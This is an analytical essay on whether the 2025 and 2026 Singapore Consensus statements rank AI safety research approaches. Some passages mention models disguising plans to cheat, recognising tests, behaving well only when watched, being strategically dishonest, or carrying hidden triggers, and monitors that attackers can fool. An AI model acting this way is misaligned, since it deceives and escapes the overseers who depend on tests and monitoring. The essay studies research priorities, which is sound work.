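# Do Consensus Statements on AI Safety Research Priorities Rank Approaches?

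## What are these statements, and what would count as ranking?

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm, whether the systems malfunction, people misuse them, or humans lose control of them. Money and trained people for this work are limited, and researchers sometimes publish consensus research-priority statements, in which many named people from different institutions jointly say what research is needed. A related type of document, the open-problems paper, has multiple authors and lists unsolved questions in a field or subfield.

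The best-known statements in AI safety are the two editions of the Singapore Consensus. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) came out of a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025, attended by more than 100 people from 11 countries. A planning committee of eight, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, prepared a draft from the International AI Safety Report (a review of the evidence backed by 33 governments) and thirteen earlier research agendas and frameworks. The committee sent the draft to every participant and revised it over several rounds of comments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) followed a second meeting in May 2026. It has a steering committee of fourteen, three lead writers and a long list of contributors from universities, government bodies, civil society and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and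 Huawei. Both editions are for scientists and policymakers, who have budgets and staff to assign and could use help deciding where. The 2026 writers hope in particular to inform research funding, standards and international coordination.

### How a name gets onto one

Sign-on means having one's name attached to a joint document, and it can commit a person to a lot or to little. In the familiar case of scientific authorship, *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), sets a strict standard. It requires an author, among other things, to have contributed substantially, drafted the work or reviewed it critically, and approved the final version. Under this standard, an author who cannot accept a sentence can hold up the paper.

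Being listed as an author on a large AI paper may not imply agreement with everything in it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) lists 59 authors, with a note that inclusion does not imply endorsement of every aspect of the report, except for the five corresponding authors. Some of the others contributed through a workshop the year before or through discussions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) carries a similar warning. Apollo Research synthesised its many authors' views on behalf of the funder Schmidt Sciences, and the result need not match any one author's view.

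A signatory endorses a text that other people have finished. More than 8,000 people signed a 2015 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The Future of Life Institute (2016) verifies signatures by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a vetting team review the entries. These checks establish that a person signed, but not how far the person agrees with any particular line of research. Signing also required little such agreement, because the letter calls AI safety research important and timely but leaves the examples to a separate article. A paper can also list endorsers alongside its authors. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with 41 authors, lists four "expert endorsers" under a separate heading.

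Most people named in the Singapore Consensus are conference contributors, who attended or commented and who appear "in their individual capacities" and not for their employers. The published accounts of the process describe feedback and revision but mention no vote and no final approval by each contributor. The bibliographic record of the 2025 edition (Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*) nevertheless lists as authors many people whom the report itself calls individual contributors. A commentary on the OECD's AI website, *Strengthening global AI Safety*, presents the document as the "shared priorities of over 100 AI experts". That description may be accurate, but a contributor who thinks one of the listed lines of research is a waste of money could stay on the list in good conscience, which an author in the medical journals' sense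 could not do as easily.

### Six approaches

An approach is a line of safety research. This section uses six as examples, and the definitions below follow the two Singapore editions fairly closely.

- Capability evaluations are tests of what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.
- Interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour. Its mechanistic branch looks for the explanation in the computations inside the network.
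- Scalable oversight covers methods by which less capable systems, or people, might supervise more capable ones, for instance by having strong models debate each other.
- Machine unlearning suppresses what a trained model knows or can do in a chosen high-risk domain, such as biohazards.
- Formal verification is mathematical proof that a piece of software, or a set of containment measures around an AI system, meets a precise specification under stated assumptions.
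- Monitoring tracks a system's inputs, outputs, written reasoning or internal activity while it runs, so that people or other software can step in.

### What "priority" means

Calling a piece of research a priority can mean that it is important, or that it should come before something else. A hospital may sincerely call staffing, hygiene and new scanners all priorities in the first sense, but if a donation will pay for only one of them, it has to decide which comes first.

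Calling research areas valuable is easily confused with ranking them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, as presented on the Singapore Conference on AI's page for its 2025 edition, calls for research areas that are "broadly agreed to be valuable, and prioritised". People can agree that twenty areas are valuable without having compared any two of them. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the article that accompanied the 2015 open letter, uses "priorities" in the plain sense of research worth doing. Its abstract says the article gives numerous examples of "worthwhile research" and cautions against treating them as an exhaustive list.

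Superlatives do not settle whether a statement ranks approaches either. The 2026 writers describe their research problems as being "of top priority", and introduce their advice to policymakers as the directions "experts judge most urgent". Both phrases sound comparative, but it is hard to know what the comparison is with. If the whole collection ranks above everything outside it, a funder learns to prefer items in the collection to items missing from it, but not how to choose among them. A useful check on any such phrase is to ask which approach ranks lower.

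### Five levels of prioritising

Between a bare list and a budget there are several intermediate steps. The sentences in quotation marks are invented.

1. Listing names approaches as worthwhile without comparing them. "Research is needed on interpretability, scalable oversight, machine unlearning and monitoring."
2. Selecting narrows the field by leaving things out. "Of the forty directions we considered, this agenda takes up nine."
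3. Stating strengths and weaknesses gives reasons for and against each approach. "Unlearning can strip a model of dangerous knowledge, but a determined user can often train the knowledge back in."
4. Ordering or tiering places approaches above and below one another. "Monitoring and capability evaluations belong in the first tier, interpretability in the second and formal verification in the third."
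5. Allocating effort says how much each approach should get. "Funders should move a third of their interpretability budget into monitoring and start no new projects on unlearning."

Strictly, ranking means placing approaches in an order, or in tiers, by how much they deserve further effort, so it begins at the fourth level. The invented sentence at the fifth level also contains a negative recommendation, which explicitly states that an approach deserves less effort than it gets, or none. The levels do not form a strict progression. Somebody can advise against one approach and have no opinion about the order of the rest, and a funder can know the order without knowing whether the top item should get twice as much as the next or fifty times as much. A long document may also order approaches in one passage and only list them elsewhere.

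Selection is the hardest level to interpret. An approach may be missing because the writers thought poorly of it, because it fell outside their remit, or because none of them worked on it. Both Singapore editions, for example, leave out AI policy research because it is outside their scope, and the 2025 writers stress that technical solutions are necessary but not sufficient. An omission counts as a judgement of merit only if the writers say what they considered and why they dropped it.

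Listing strengths and weaknesses comes closer to ranking, but it doesn't establish an order, because the same weakness can be a reason to fund an approach or to abandon it. Unlearning is easy to undo, for example, which may be a reason to fund better unlearning or to give up on it and spend the money on monitoring. To rank the six approaches, a reader would need some common measure that accounts for how likely a repair is, what it would cost and what else the money could do.

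### Ranking risks is a different exercise

Much of the prioritising in AI safety concerns risks. In the 2025 edition, risk assessment serves to "prioritise risks" and to decide whether they cross a threshold that requires action. Someone might conclude from such an assessment that AI-assisted biological attacks are a more serious danger than deepfakes. Ranking risks this way would still leave the choice of research largely open.

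The 2026 edition's advice to policymakers shows why. Under biological and chemical security, it lists studies of how much a model helps a would-be attacker, filters on training data, unlearning that resists tampering, and screening of commercial DNA orders. A government that put biological risk first would still have to choose among those four. Approaches also recur across risks, with some form of monitoring listed under cyber misuse, mental health, AI agents and loss of control. An approach that isn't the first choice against any single risk might still be the best overall because it helps a little with many. The gravest risk may also be one that no existing approach does much to reduce. Ranking approaches from a ranking of risks therefore requires an estimate of how far each approach would reduce each risk, and at what cost.

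### Total value and the value of a little more

Even among approaches, "best" can refer to total value or marginal value. Total value is the good that all the work on an approach does, while marginal value is the good that one more researcher or dollar would do, given the effort already there.

One approach can be more valuable in total while another is the better use of additional money. Suppose that x million dollars spent on approach A prevents 2√x units of harm, while the same amount spent on approach B prevents √x. The square root represents diminishing returns, so each further million achieves less than the last. Suppose also that A already has 100 million dollars and B has 4 million. A then prevents 20 units of harm and B only 2, so A is ten times as valuable in total. But another million would prevent about 0.1 more units through A and about 0.24 through B, so it should go to B.

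A is not necessarily overrated as a field of research. With 104 million dollars to divide between the two, the best split equalises what the last dollar achieves in each, giving about 83 million to A and 21 million to B. A should therefore get less than it does now, but still about four times as much as B. So someone can recommend against putting more into an approach while thinking it the most valuable one. These figures are made up, and real returns may be less smooth, since some research achieves little until a team reaches a certain size. Still, any advice about where further effort should go depends on a view of how much effort is already there.

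*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), conducted for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, made a similar distinction. It had separate questions on how far solving a research area would reduce severe harm and on whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. The value of a full solution differs slightly from the value of the work so far, but we can infer little from either alone about the value of additional funding.

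A ranking meant for funders may be poor career advice for researchers, whose best choice depends more on their own skills. For example, a specialist in formal proof may do more good in a crowded area of formal verification than as a beginner in monitoring.

### The question

We want to find out which of the five levels these documents reach when they compare approaches rather than risks, and whether any of the documents contains a negative recommendation.

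The second question is whether broad sign-on is the cause. If a document with a hundred names lists approaches without ranking them, the number of names explains this only if the same people, with the same knowledge and the same readers in mind, would have ranked them had they not needed to put their names to a common text. They may not know enough to rank, or may have set out to map the field, in which case a smaller group would have written much the same thing. We can't rerun the Singapore conference with fewer people, so the evidence has to come from comparisons with experts who answer a survey individually, single teams that publish under their own name, and broad groups in other fields that had to set priorities together. Sign-on is a less likely explanation if small teams also stop at lists, or if large groups in other fields manage to rank.

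## Does the 2025 Singapore Consensus rank anything?

The 2025 Singapore Consensus does not rank approaches. It lists nearly 60 research topics and explains the strengths and weaknesses of many of them. It says in a few places that a topic has had too little attention, but never that one has had too much.

### How the document came about

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, organised the meeting of 26 April 2025. In her opening remarks, Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, asked the participants to "co-create a roadmap for global AI safety research" and thanked the eight members of the planning committee (Teo, 2025, *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*). The committee that drafted and revised the document consisted of Bengio, Russell, Max Tegmark, Dawn Song, Luke Ong, Tegan Maharaj, Xue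 Lan and Zhang Yaqin.

The Singapore Conference on AI's *Programme for SCAI 2025* (2025) has no slot for voting, scoring topics or approving a text. It lists three sessions, on development, risk assessment and control, plus an hour of breakout groups. These total five hours, or about five minutes for each topic in the finished document. The day closed with a summary of key takeaways, and the organisers published the document twelve days later, on 8 May.

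The five-hour schedule is a poor explanation for the lack of a ranking. A hundred people could hardly have agreed on an order for 60 topics through discussion in that time, but each could have filled in a scoring form in much less. No published account mentions such a form.

No published account gives contributors a veto. Participants could object to a passage in the comments, and the committee may have changed the text in response to strong objections, but the final wording seems to have been the committee's decision. The Singapore Conference on AI (2025) website labels people "Participant" or, if they sat on the committee, "Programme Committee". The conference's page *Freya HEMPLEMAN* (2025) uses "Contributor" for a member of the International AI Safety Report's secretariat. None of these labels implies that the person approved the text.

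Most of the people named probably thought the topics worthwhile on the whole. We can't infer much about any single topic, because the same hundred names are attached to all of them and the organisers published no count of who supported each one.

### Three parts and nearly 60 topics

The document has three parts. The part on risk assessment covers ways to find out how dangerous an AI system is. These include uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task, such as planning a cyberattack, with and without the system's help. They also include forecasting methods from nuclear safety and aviation, and secure arrangements for outside testing. Ideally, the testers would not see the model's inner workings and the developer would not see the exact tests. Other entries cover the science of measurement, dangerous capabilities and the risk of losing control of a system altogether.

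The part on development follows a classic scheme from safety engineering. Developers first specify what they want a system to do and check that this is what people need. They then build the system to meet the specification and verify that it does. Interpretability and formal verification belong to the verification step, while machine unlearning belongs to the building step.

The part on control deals with systems already in use. It runs from ordinary monitoring and off-switches to methods for containing a very capable system that resists its overseers. It also covers ways to trace AI-generated content and AI agents across the internet, and research on how society could withstand disruption.

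The Singapore Consensus lists at least eight topics in risk assessment, 28 in development and 21 in control, counting every entry that has its own heading or label. Other ways of counting would give different totals. For instance, hardware-enabled mechanisms appear twice, once as a way to see what someone is running on a chip and once as a way to block it.

The order of the parts in the 2025 Singapore Consensus does not indicate their importance. Development comes first in the abstract and came first at the meeting, but the body starts with risk assessment. Length does not indicate importance either. The Singapore Consensus gives scalable oversight a full paragraph and unlearning only part of a line, but it never suggests that this reflects how much effort either deserves.

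The Singapore Consensus labels some topics "areas of mutual interest", its term for research that rivals gain from sharing. One example is records of serious AI incidents, which it compares to the accident data that competing aircraft manufacturers share voluntarily. This label is the closest thing in the document to a tier, because only some topics have it. But it concerns how safe and useful the work is to share. A topic could be ideal for cooperation between rivals and still be a poor use of additional funding, and some of the most valuable research might be too sensitive to share.

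### Limits that become reasons for more work

Many entries describe a method and its limits, then list "frontiers for future work". That phrase occurs at least ten times, and close variants such as "research frontiers" occur at least eight times.

Model editing means making a precise change to a trained model, for example to stop it flattering its users. The Singapore Consensus suggests that editing could be more efficient than fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, and that its effects might carry over better to new situations. It acknowledges that today's tools are limited in their "effectiveness and competitiveness". It calls for research on their "scalability and efficacy", which would mostly address those same limitations.

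Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with the skill can alter them. Research on tamper resistance tries to build models that stay safe even then, but the Singapore Consensus reports that a few dozen steps of fine-tuning on harmful data can often undo the best current protections. It calls for new ways of training models from the start, and for teaching models false but harmless information about dangerous topics. It adds that monitoring the wider AI ecosystem would also help with openly available models, but it doesn't say whether monitoring or tamper resistance should be funded first if the budget is limited.

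The Singapore Consensus treats formal verification the same way, although the method's promise is much greater. Formal verification "provides a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions", but current methods can't give strong assurances about how the most advanced systems behave. The Singapore Consensus says that continued work may help, but doesn't estimate how likely this is or how long it would take. A funder would need at least a rough idea of both to weigh formal verification against something like monitoring, which offers no guarantees but already works to some extent.

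The Singapore Consensus does not give a topic lower priority even when it considers the problem unsolvable. It describes disagreement among people over how AI should behave as "a fundamentally unsolvable problem", and then recommends research on fair ways to handle it, such as processes modelled on voting. It also says that current tools for explainability, which tries to trace a model's behaviour to features of its inputs, are often unreliable, and that this highlights the value of improving them.

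Each of these recommendations may well be right. People have long managed disagreement without resolving it, and an unreliable tool can be worth fixing. But the entries don't show what evidence would make a topic *less* deserving of research, since partial success, failure and insolubility all lead to a call for more. The admitted limits are still useful. They include details that a bare list would have left out, such as how easily fine-tuning undoes a safeguard, and a programme officer could use these in her own ranking.

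### Looking for comparisons

The Singapore Consensus makes its clearest comparative claim about model organisms. These are AI models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, to test whether safety methods can detect it. The Singapore Consensus says that "one survey study" found this area underrepresented despite its importance. It cites the study only as "Delaney" and leaves it out of the reference list, but the study is almost certainly the literature review by Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*.

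Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to a single category. Improving human feedback accounted for 31 papers, mechanistic interpretability for 19 and model organisms for one. The researchers also considered whether reputation, regulation or commercial usefulness would push the companies towards each kind of research, and concluded that three areas might progress slowly without outside support: model organisms, multi-agent safety (the risks that arise when AI systems interact) and safety by design. The Singapore Consensus includes all three as topics but repeats the warning only for model organisms.

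The counts are weak support for a claim about the whole field, because they cover only three companies and leave out research done elsewhere and work those companies chose not to publish. A small share of papers also doesn't show that an area deserves a larger one. Delaney and colleagues warn that their paper can't identify promising funding opportunities on its own, because they did not assess how promising each approach is, whether it might do harm, or which institutions are well placed to pursue it. The judgement that model organisms are important comes from the Singapore Consensus, which says they are useful for testing safety methods but doesn't compare the case for them with the case for other research.

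If one area has less than its fair share of a fixed pool of researchers, some other area has more, but the Singapore Consensus doesn't identify which. Based on the paper counts, the two obvious candidates are human feedback and interpretability, although their large shares may be justified. The omission may also reflect a hope that the pool would grow, so that no area would have to lose researchers.

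Some other passages suggest that certain areas are neglected. The Singapore Consensus notes that researchers have done little empirical work on modular systems, which split a task among narrow components so that people can monitor what passes between them. It also says that AI risk assessment has so far made little use of structured forecasting methods that are common in other industries. These remarks could help a funder looking for gaps, but a gap may exist because nobody has thought of filling it or because several people considered it and decided it wasn't worth filling.

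The document also calls some methods "principal", but only for narrow purposes, so the label doesn't help someone choose between methods with different purposes. It calls tracing and labelling AI-generated content "a principal defence" against deepfakes and misinformation. It calls adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to make it fail, the "principal technique" for making models resist deliberate attacks.

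The Singapore Consensus comes closer to criticism in a remark about mechanistic interpretability. It says that current research aims for scalable techniques that "beat black-box baselines" at finding and fixing flaws. Black-box methods examine only a model's inputs and outputs, so the remark implies that looking inside the model does not yet reliably work better. A sceptic could recommend spending less on interpretability until it does, but the Singapore Consensus treats outperforming black-box methods as the field's next task.

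The 2025 Singapore Consensus never says that an approach gets too much effort. It comes closest in two cautions. It says that methods for drawing *more* dangerous capabilities out of a model could be sensitive to share, but a method can be funded without being published. It also describes a case in which a developer trained a model not to make plans to cheat and the model learned to disguise its plans, but the paper doesn't say that developers should stop training models this way.

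The 2025 Singapore Consensus nearly asks for a ranking in one place, its passage on loss of control, where it lists comparing some approaches as a research topic. It suggests taking "the most promising control strategies" and estimating how likely each is to succeed, and gives the example of an MIT group's work on nested oversight, where weaker systems supervise stronger ones in a chain. It doesn't say which strategies are the most promising, but such estimates are a large part of what anyone would need to rank approaches, along with their costs and the amount of effort already going into them.

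### Why the format needs no comparison

The 2025 Singapore Consensus is organised around defence in depth, using several imperfect safeguards together so that one catches what another misses. A developer might test a model for dangerous abilities, train it to refuse harmful requests and monitor it after release. An accident or attack does damage only if it gets past all of these.

Suppose testing fails to stop a given harm 50% of the time, training 20% and monitoring 10%, and the failures are independent. All three would then fail together 1% of the time (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1). Without testing, the weakest of the three, that would rise to 2%. Even a safeguard that works only half the time therefore halves the remaining risk, and nobody has to rank it against monitoring to see that it is worth having.

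This makes a long list easy to justify, but it doesn't settle how to spend money. In the example, halving the failure rate of any one safeguard lowers the overall risk to 0.5%. The next dollar should therefore go to the safeguard whose failure rate is cheapest to halve, and identifying it requires comparing approaches.

The multiplication also assumes that the safeguards are independent. A model that can detect when people are watching it might pass its tests and behave well under monitoring for the same reason, and the two safeguards would then provide much less protection than the multiplication suggests. The Singapore Consensus recognizes the general problem and proposes research that combines several control strategies and tries to estimate their *joint* chance of success. Without such estimates, it is hard to know which safeguards add protection and which mostly duplicate others.

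The committee also wanted to be inclusive of the topics that participants suggested. To do that, it only had to judge whether each suggestion was worthwhile, and most suggestions from experts will be. The format did not require it to compare the topics it included. A committee that had to fit its recommendations into a budget, or even onto one page, would have had to choose which worthwhile topics to drop.

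### What the organisers claimed

The organisers' stated goals for the event were more ambitious than their descriptions of the finished document. According to the Singapore Conference on AI, a key goal was "identifying and prioritising" research areas. *SCAI 2025*, its page about the event, says that participants came to "collectively articulate and set priorities". The organisers say that the finished document aims to demonstrate "substantial consensus" around important research domains. Their summary of 8 May mentions identifying priorities and demonstrating consensus, but does not mention an order.

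The Singapore Consensus places safety research above other AI research. This is a weak form of prioritisation, but it could matter to a government deciding whether to fund any safety research.

Two IMDA representatives gave the official defence of the Consensus in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, a commentary on the OECD's AI website. They say it is "not merely a list of ideas" but a response to growing concern that AI capabilities are outpacing people's ability to evaluate and govern them. However, a list can also be a response to a concern. They then name three research areas that deserve "urgent and sustained attention": risk assessment, development and control. These areas cover everything in the document, so naming them doesn't rank any of its contents above the rest.

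The commentary is more convincing about the Consensus's practical uses. It argues that the document gives governments, including members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, a common language for working together, and that it encourages universities to take up safety research. A shared vocabulary is useful if officials in one country use "control" for what officials in another call "monitoring", and it doesn't require a ranking. The commentary also calls the Consensus a roadmap, as the minister had. That label is harder to accept, because a roadmap would normally show what comes first or which routes to avoid.

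Some of those involved also wanted to show that agreement was possible. In February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom had declined to sign a joint declaration at an AI summit in Paris. Tegmark told Davies (2025), in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, that the summit had left a "misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". He praised Singapore's government for showing otherwise, and pointed out that companies could discuss their safety concerns without giving away commercial secrets. A list suits this purpose because American and Chinese scientists' support for the same 60 topics is informative even if they would disagree about which ten to fund. Publishing that disagreement would have made the message less clear.

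IMDA later supported a workshop in Singapore to review the document before its next edition. The invitation from Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub, titled *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, opens with the question of which safety priorities "matter most". The organisers planned to ask which priorities were still urgent, which needed updating and what the field had overlooked. They set aside part of the event for "priority mapping", in which participants would decide together what the next edition should emphasise.

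## What did the 2026 Singapore Consensus change?

The 2026 edition criticises some approaches more sharply than the 2025 edition did, and it gives policymakers a shorter list of urgent directions. It also says that contributors disagree about how to prioritise. It still does not rank approaches, and it never says that any of them deserves less effort.

### The second meeting

More than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*. IMDA, the organiser, gives the dates as 17 to 19 May on its event page, *International Scientific Exchange 2026* (2026). All eight members of the 2025 planning committee joined the new steering committee of fourteen. The six new members include Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, and Wan Sie Lee of IMDA.

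Three lead writers worked on the text, which went to the committee and all participants for several rounds of comments. As in 2025, the published description of the process mentions no vote and no scoring of topics.

The stated aims give some reason to expect a ranking. IMDA argues that countries need to cooperate to "optimise limited resources", and the 2026 Singapore Consensus aims to "surface areas that require more investment". But it does not mention looking for areas that require less, and it calls for more public and private spending on safety research as a whole.

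### Critical developments and urgent directions

The 2026 Singapore Consensus calls three recent developments critical in its opening pages. Each of its four main chapters then starts with developments since the previous meeting (thirteen across the four chapters) and lists research priorities in response to each. The 2025 chapters had no such passages. These additions give readers a reason to do some research now and leave other research for later.

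Cyberattacks are one example. Anthropic reported that someone had misused its model for a largely automated set of attacks in 2025, and its later Claude Mythos Preview model was much better at hacking. The 2026 Singapore Consensus reports a broad expectation that such skills will spread to other models and cause disruption within months. It recommends research on the most serious ways an attack could unfold, harder tests of cyber capabilities, AI tools that favour defenders, and faster ways to distribute software patches. This reasoning gives a funder reason to think the threat is serious and close, but no basis for choosing which of these responses to fund first.

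The 2026 Singapore Consensus gives deadlines, and the 2025 edition had nothing like them. It says that better tests for dangerous capabilities may be critical within several months, and that government preparation for AI-enabled terrorism may be "particularly crucial in the coming months". These deadlines are useful because research that needs ten years to produce results can't help with a threat that arrives within one. A funder could use them to sort the topics by how soon each might produce results, but the 2026 edition doesn't estimate how long each topic would take.

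The advice to policymakers comes closer to a shortlist. It sets out the directions "experts judge most urgent" in seven areas: cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety, mental health and consumer protection, AI agents in the economy, open-weight models, and loss of control. The cross-references in these areas point to 16 of the 21 topics that have their own headings in the main report, which gives a sense of how selective the advice is.

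The five missing topics are truthfulness and honesty, interactions among multiple agents, quantitative verification, understanding how systems behave (which includes mechanistic interpretability), and infrastructure and institutions for AI agents. The last is partly covered, because the urgent directions include ways to identify AI agents, which the main report discusses under that heading.

This is a fairly mild form of selection, the second of the five levels of prioritising. The omission of verification and interpretability might reflect a low opinion of them, since the main report is also sceptical about both. But designing agents that stay safe when they interact with one another is also missing, even though the 2026 Singapore Consensus calls it "crucial". It gives no reason for any of the omissions, so a funder shouldn't assume the missing topics rank lowest.

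After the seven areas, the 2026 Singapore Consensus names five directions that matter in all of them: agreed risk thresholds, secure arrangements for outside testing, good safety processes within organisations, shared incident reporting, and hardware that lets companies or states prove they are keeping their commitments. These directions are a better candidate for a top tier. A funder who can't decide which risk is worst has a good reason to start with research that helps against all of them, although the Consensus doesn't recommend this.

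### Strengths and weaknesses for every topic

Each of the 21 topics now opens with short notes headed "Updates", "Advantages" and "Challenges". The 2025 edition described the limits of many topics in its running text, but the 2026 edition describes them for every topic, in the same format. The whole document is therefore at the third level, which is stating strengths and weaknesses.

The table paraphrases the notes in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* on the six approaches used as examples here. The notes for unlearning cover the wider topic of avoiding hazardous capabilities. A safety case, mentioned under scalable oversight, is a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptably low.

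| Approach | Advantage | Challenge | In the urgent directions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | Almost all developers use them | Results carry over poorly to the real world, and some models recognise tests | Yes |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Offers unique ways to find and address deception | Its unique practical value is unclear | No |
| Scalable oversight | Can form part of a safety case | Not uniquely useful for safety, and may add to risk | Yes |
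| Machine unlearning | Belongs to a large toolkit for limiting what systems can do | Not always reliable or competitive | Yes |
| Formal verification | Could provide high confidence if it succeeds | Not practical for the most advanced systems | No |
| Monitoring | Simple to implement and highly useful | Imperfect, and attackers can fool it | Yes |

Ranking the approaches in tiers on this basis, with monitoring at the top and formal verification at the bottom, would reflect only how well they work today, not their priority for research. Monitoring, for instance, is already nearly universal among leading developers.

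The notes also measure different things for different topics. The "advantage" listed for assessing safety within organisations is that most failures stem partly from poor risk management, which is a reason to care about the problem. The "challenge" listed for truthfulness is that recent models have sometimes been strategically dishonest, which again describes the problem rather than how well research on it is going.

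The 2026 Singapore Consensus compares two approaches most directly in its discussion of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Developers want to keep dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge of biological weapons, out of these models even if someone later tries to train it in. They can filter the relevant text out of the training data, or train the model normally and apply unlearning afterwards. The Consensus cites an experiment by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues in which filtering made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning than methods applied after training did. It says that attempts at tamper-resistant unlearning have "broadly struggled" and that the best methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning.

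For this purpose, the evidence cited in the 2026 Singapore Consensus favours filtering over unlearning. The Consensus recommends further research on both, and concludes that the poor results for unlearning show a need for more tamper-resistant algorithms. A funder might conclude from the same results that money for unlearning should move to filtering, at least until someone has a better idea for unlearning. The Consensus mentions elsewhere that filtering experiments are expensive and slow, which could be a reason to prefer unlearning, but it doesn't compare the costs.

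### Resilience as a fourth pillar

The 2025 Singapore Consensus covered research on how society could withstand AI-related disruption in one short subsection at the end of its part on control. The 2026 Singapore Consensus made societal resilience a fourth part, alongside risk assessment, development and control. It explains that incidents have grown over the past year despite efforts to prevent them.

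Some of this promotion is relabeling. The 2025 Singapore Consensus put methods for tracing AI-generated content, tracking hardware and authenticating AI agents under control, and the 2026 version moved them to resilience. The longer treatment of incident response is more of a real addition, as is a passage on institutions for an economy with many AI agents, such as reputation systems and ways for agents to make contracts.

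The new part of the 2026 Singapore Consensus includes an argument about order. It says that people learn to be resilient through practice but may have few chances to practise before the greatest risks arrive, so managing today's smaller harms is valuable partly as preparation. This is a good reason to start early on incident response. It doesn't settle whether a government's next grant should go to resilience or prevention, which the Consensus presents as complements.

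### The sharpest judgements

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is most critical of mechanistic interpretability. It says it is unclear whether new mechanistic techniques are broadly useful, or whether they can compete with simpler mechanistic methods or with black-box methods. It acknowledges that some developers have begun to use interpretability in alignment tests and to monitor models as they run.

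The 2026 Singapore Consensus changed the goal for interpretability research. The 2025 edition called for techniques that beat black-box methods, which assumed that the effort was worthwhile. The 2026 edition makes it the principal goal to find out "if and how" new techniques offer practical advantages, which leaves open the possibility that the effort was not worthwhile. It expresses doubt about the approach but still recommends studying it further, without saying what result would settle the matter, how long researchers should keep trying, or what should happen to the funding if the techniques offer no advantage.

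The criticism of scalable oversight is different because it concerns possible harm. The 2026 Singapore Consensus says these techniques are "not uniquely useful for safety" and may worsen risks if developers use them to build systems that humans can't reliably monitor. It also warns against safetywashing, a term it takes from Ren and colleagues (2024) for using safety to justify research with no net value for safety.

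Suppose a company wants a model to write programs too long for any person to check. It has two copies of the model debate whether a program is sound, and a person judges the debate. The debate may expose dangerous flaws, but it also produces better feedback for training, which lets the company build a more capable programming model than it otherwise could. Whether the research on debate was good for safety depends partly on what the company would have done without it. The research probably helped if the company would have trained the model anyway with worse supervision, but it may have done more harm than good if poor supervision would have held the company back.

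The 2026 Singapore Consensus makes no negative recommendation about scalable oversight, though its warning could justify one, such as that public funders should leave this research to companies, which have commercial reasons to pay for it. It lists several research frontiers for scalable oversight, and its urgent directions include work on whether AI overseers are trustworthy. This is consistent with the warning if the intent is to support research that tests overseers while being wary of research that mainly makes stronger models possible, but the document never states this distinction.

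The 2026 Singapore Consensus also applies the warning unevenly. *bpomo's Shortform*, on LessWrong, points out that a good evaluation can double as a training environment, so testing a model for a skill may help a company teach it. The Consensus expresses no such concern about evaluations. It does warn of "pluralism washing" in research on making AI systems reflect diverse views, where technical work can distract from deeper problems of bias and power. It calls for approaching this research carefully, but doesn't suggest doing less of it.

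The 2026 Singapore Consensus adds little to the 2025 edition's verdict on quantitative verification, though its wording sounds harsh. It says that current methods are not common or practical for frontier (the most advanced) AI systems. The 2025 edition also acknowledged that these methods could not provide strong assurances about such systems, and both editions say that continued work may help. Neither judgement rules out using formal proofs on smaller targets, such as a piece of AI-written code.

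The 2026 edition presents formal verification and "guaranteed safety by design" less favourably than the 2025 edition did, but its verdict on them changed less. The 2025 edition gave quantitative and formal verification one heading and "guaranteed safety by design" another, with three research programmes under the second. The 2026 edition combines them under a single heading and reduces the programmes to a sentence. It also drops the claim that formal verification provides a 100% guarantee under specified assumptions. One could reasonably infer that the writers have become less enthusiastic, although they don't say so.

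The 2026 Singapore Consensus says that the science on child safety is mature and that the obstacle is adoption. This judgement has the clearest implication for spending of any in the document. If the tools work and companies aren't using them, another dollar of research is probably worth less than a dollar spent on getting companies to use them. The document also says that the largest barrier to labelling AI-generated content is getting methods standardised and built into products, and that existing methods could probably have prevented some recent incidents.

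Even so, the 2026 Singapore Consensus doesn't recommend less research. It responds to the preventable incidents by proposing research on why organisations fail to apply safeguards. The science of child safety also can't be mature in every respect, because the Consensus reports that open models have helped drive a large increase in sexual deepfakes. It asks for tests of whether safeguards in those models resist removal, and for tools to filter training data. "Mature" seems to fit models that a company controls better than models that anyone can alter.

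### What disappeared

Several topics from 2025 lost their own headings. If the writers had explained why, the explanations might have amounted to negative recommendations.

The 2025 Singapore Consensus had a section on metrology, the science of measurement. The 2026 version moves much of that content under system evaluations, where it discusses whether benchmarks predict real-world behaviour and whether others can reproduce the results. It drops the discussion of what AI safety could borrow from insurers' methods of calculating risk.

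Targeted model editing also lost its section, although the introduction to the development chapter still lists it among the techniques the chapter covers. If the writers had decided that editing was a poor use of research effort, they would probably have removed it from the introduction too. The leftover mention looks more like the result of reorganising a long document in a hurry.

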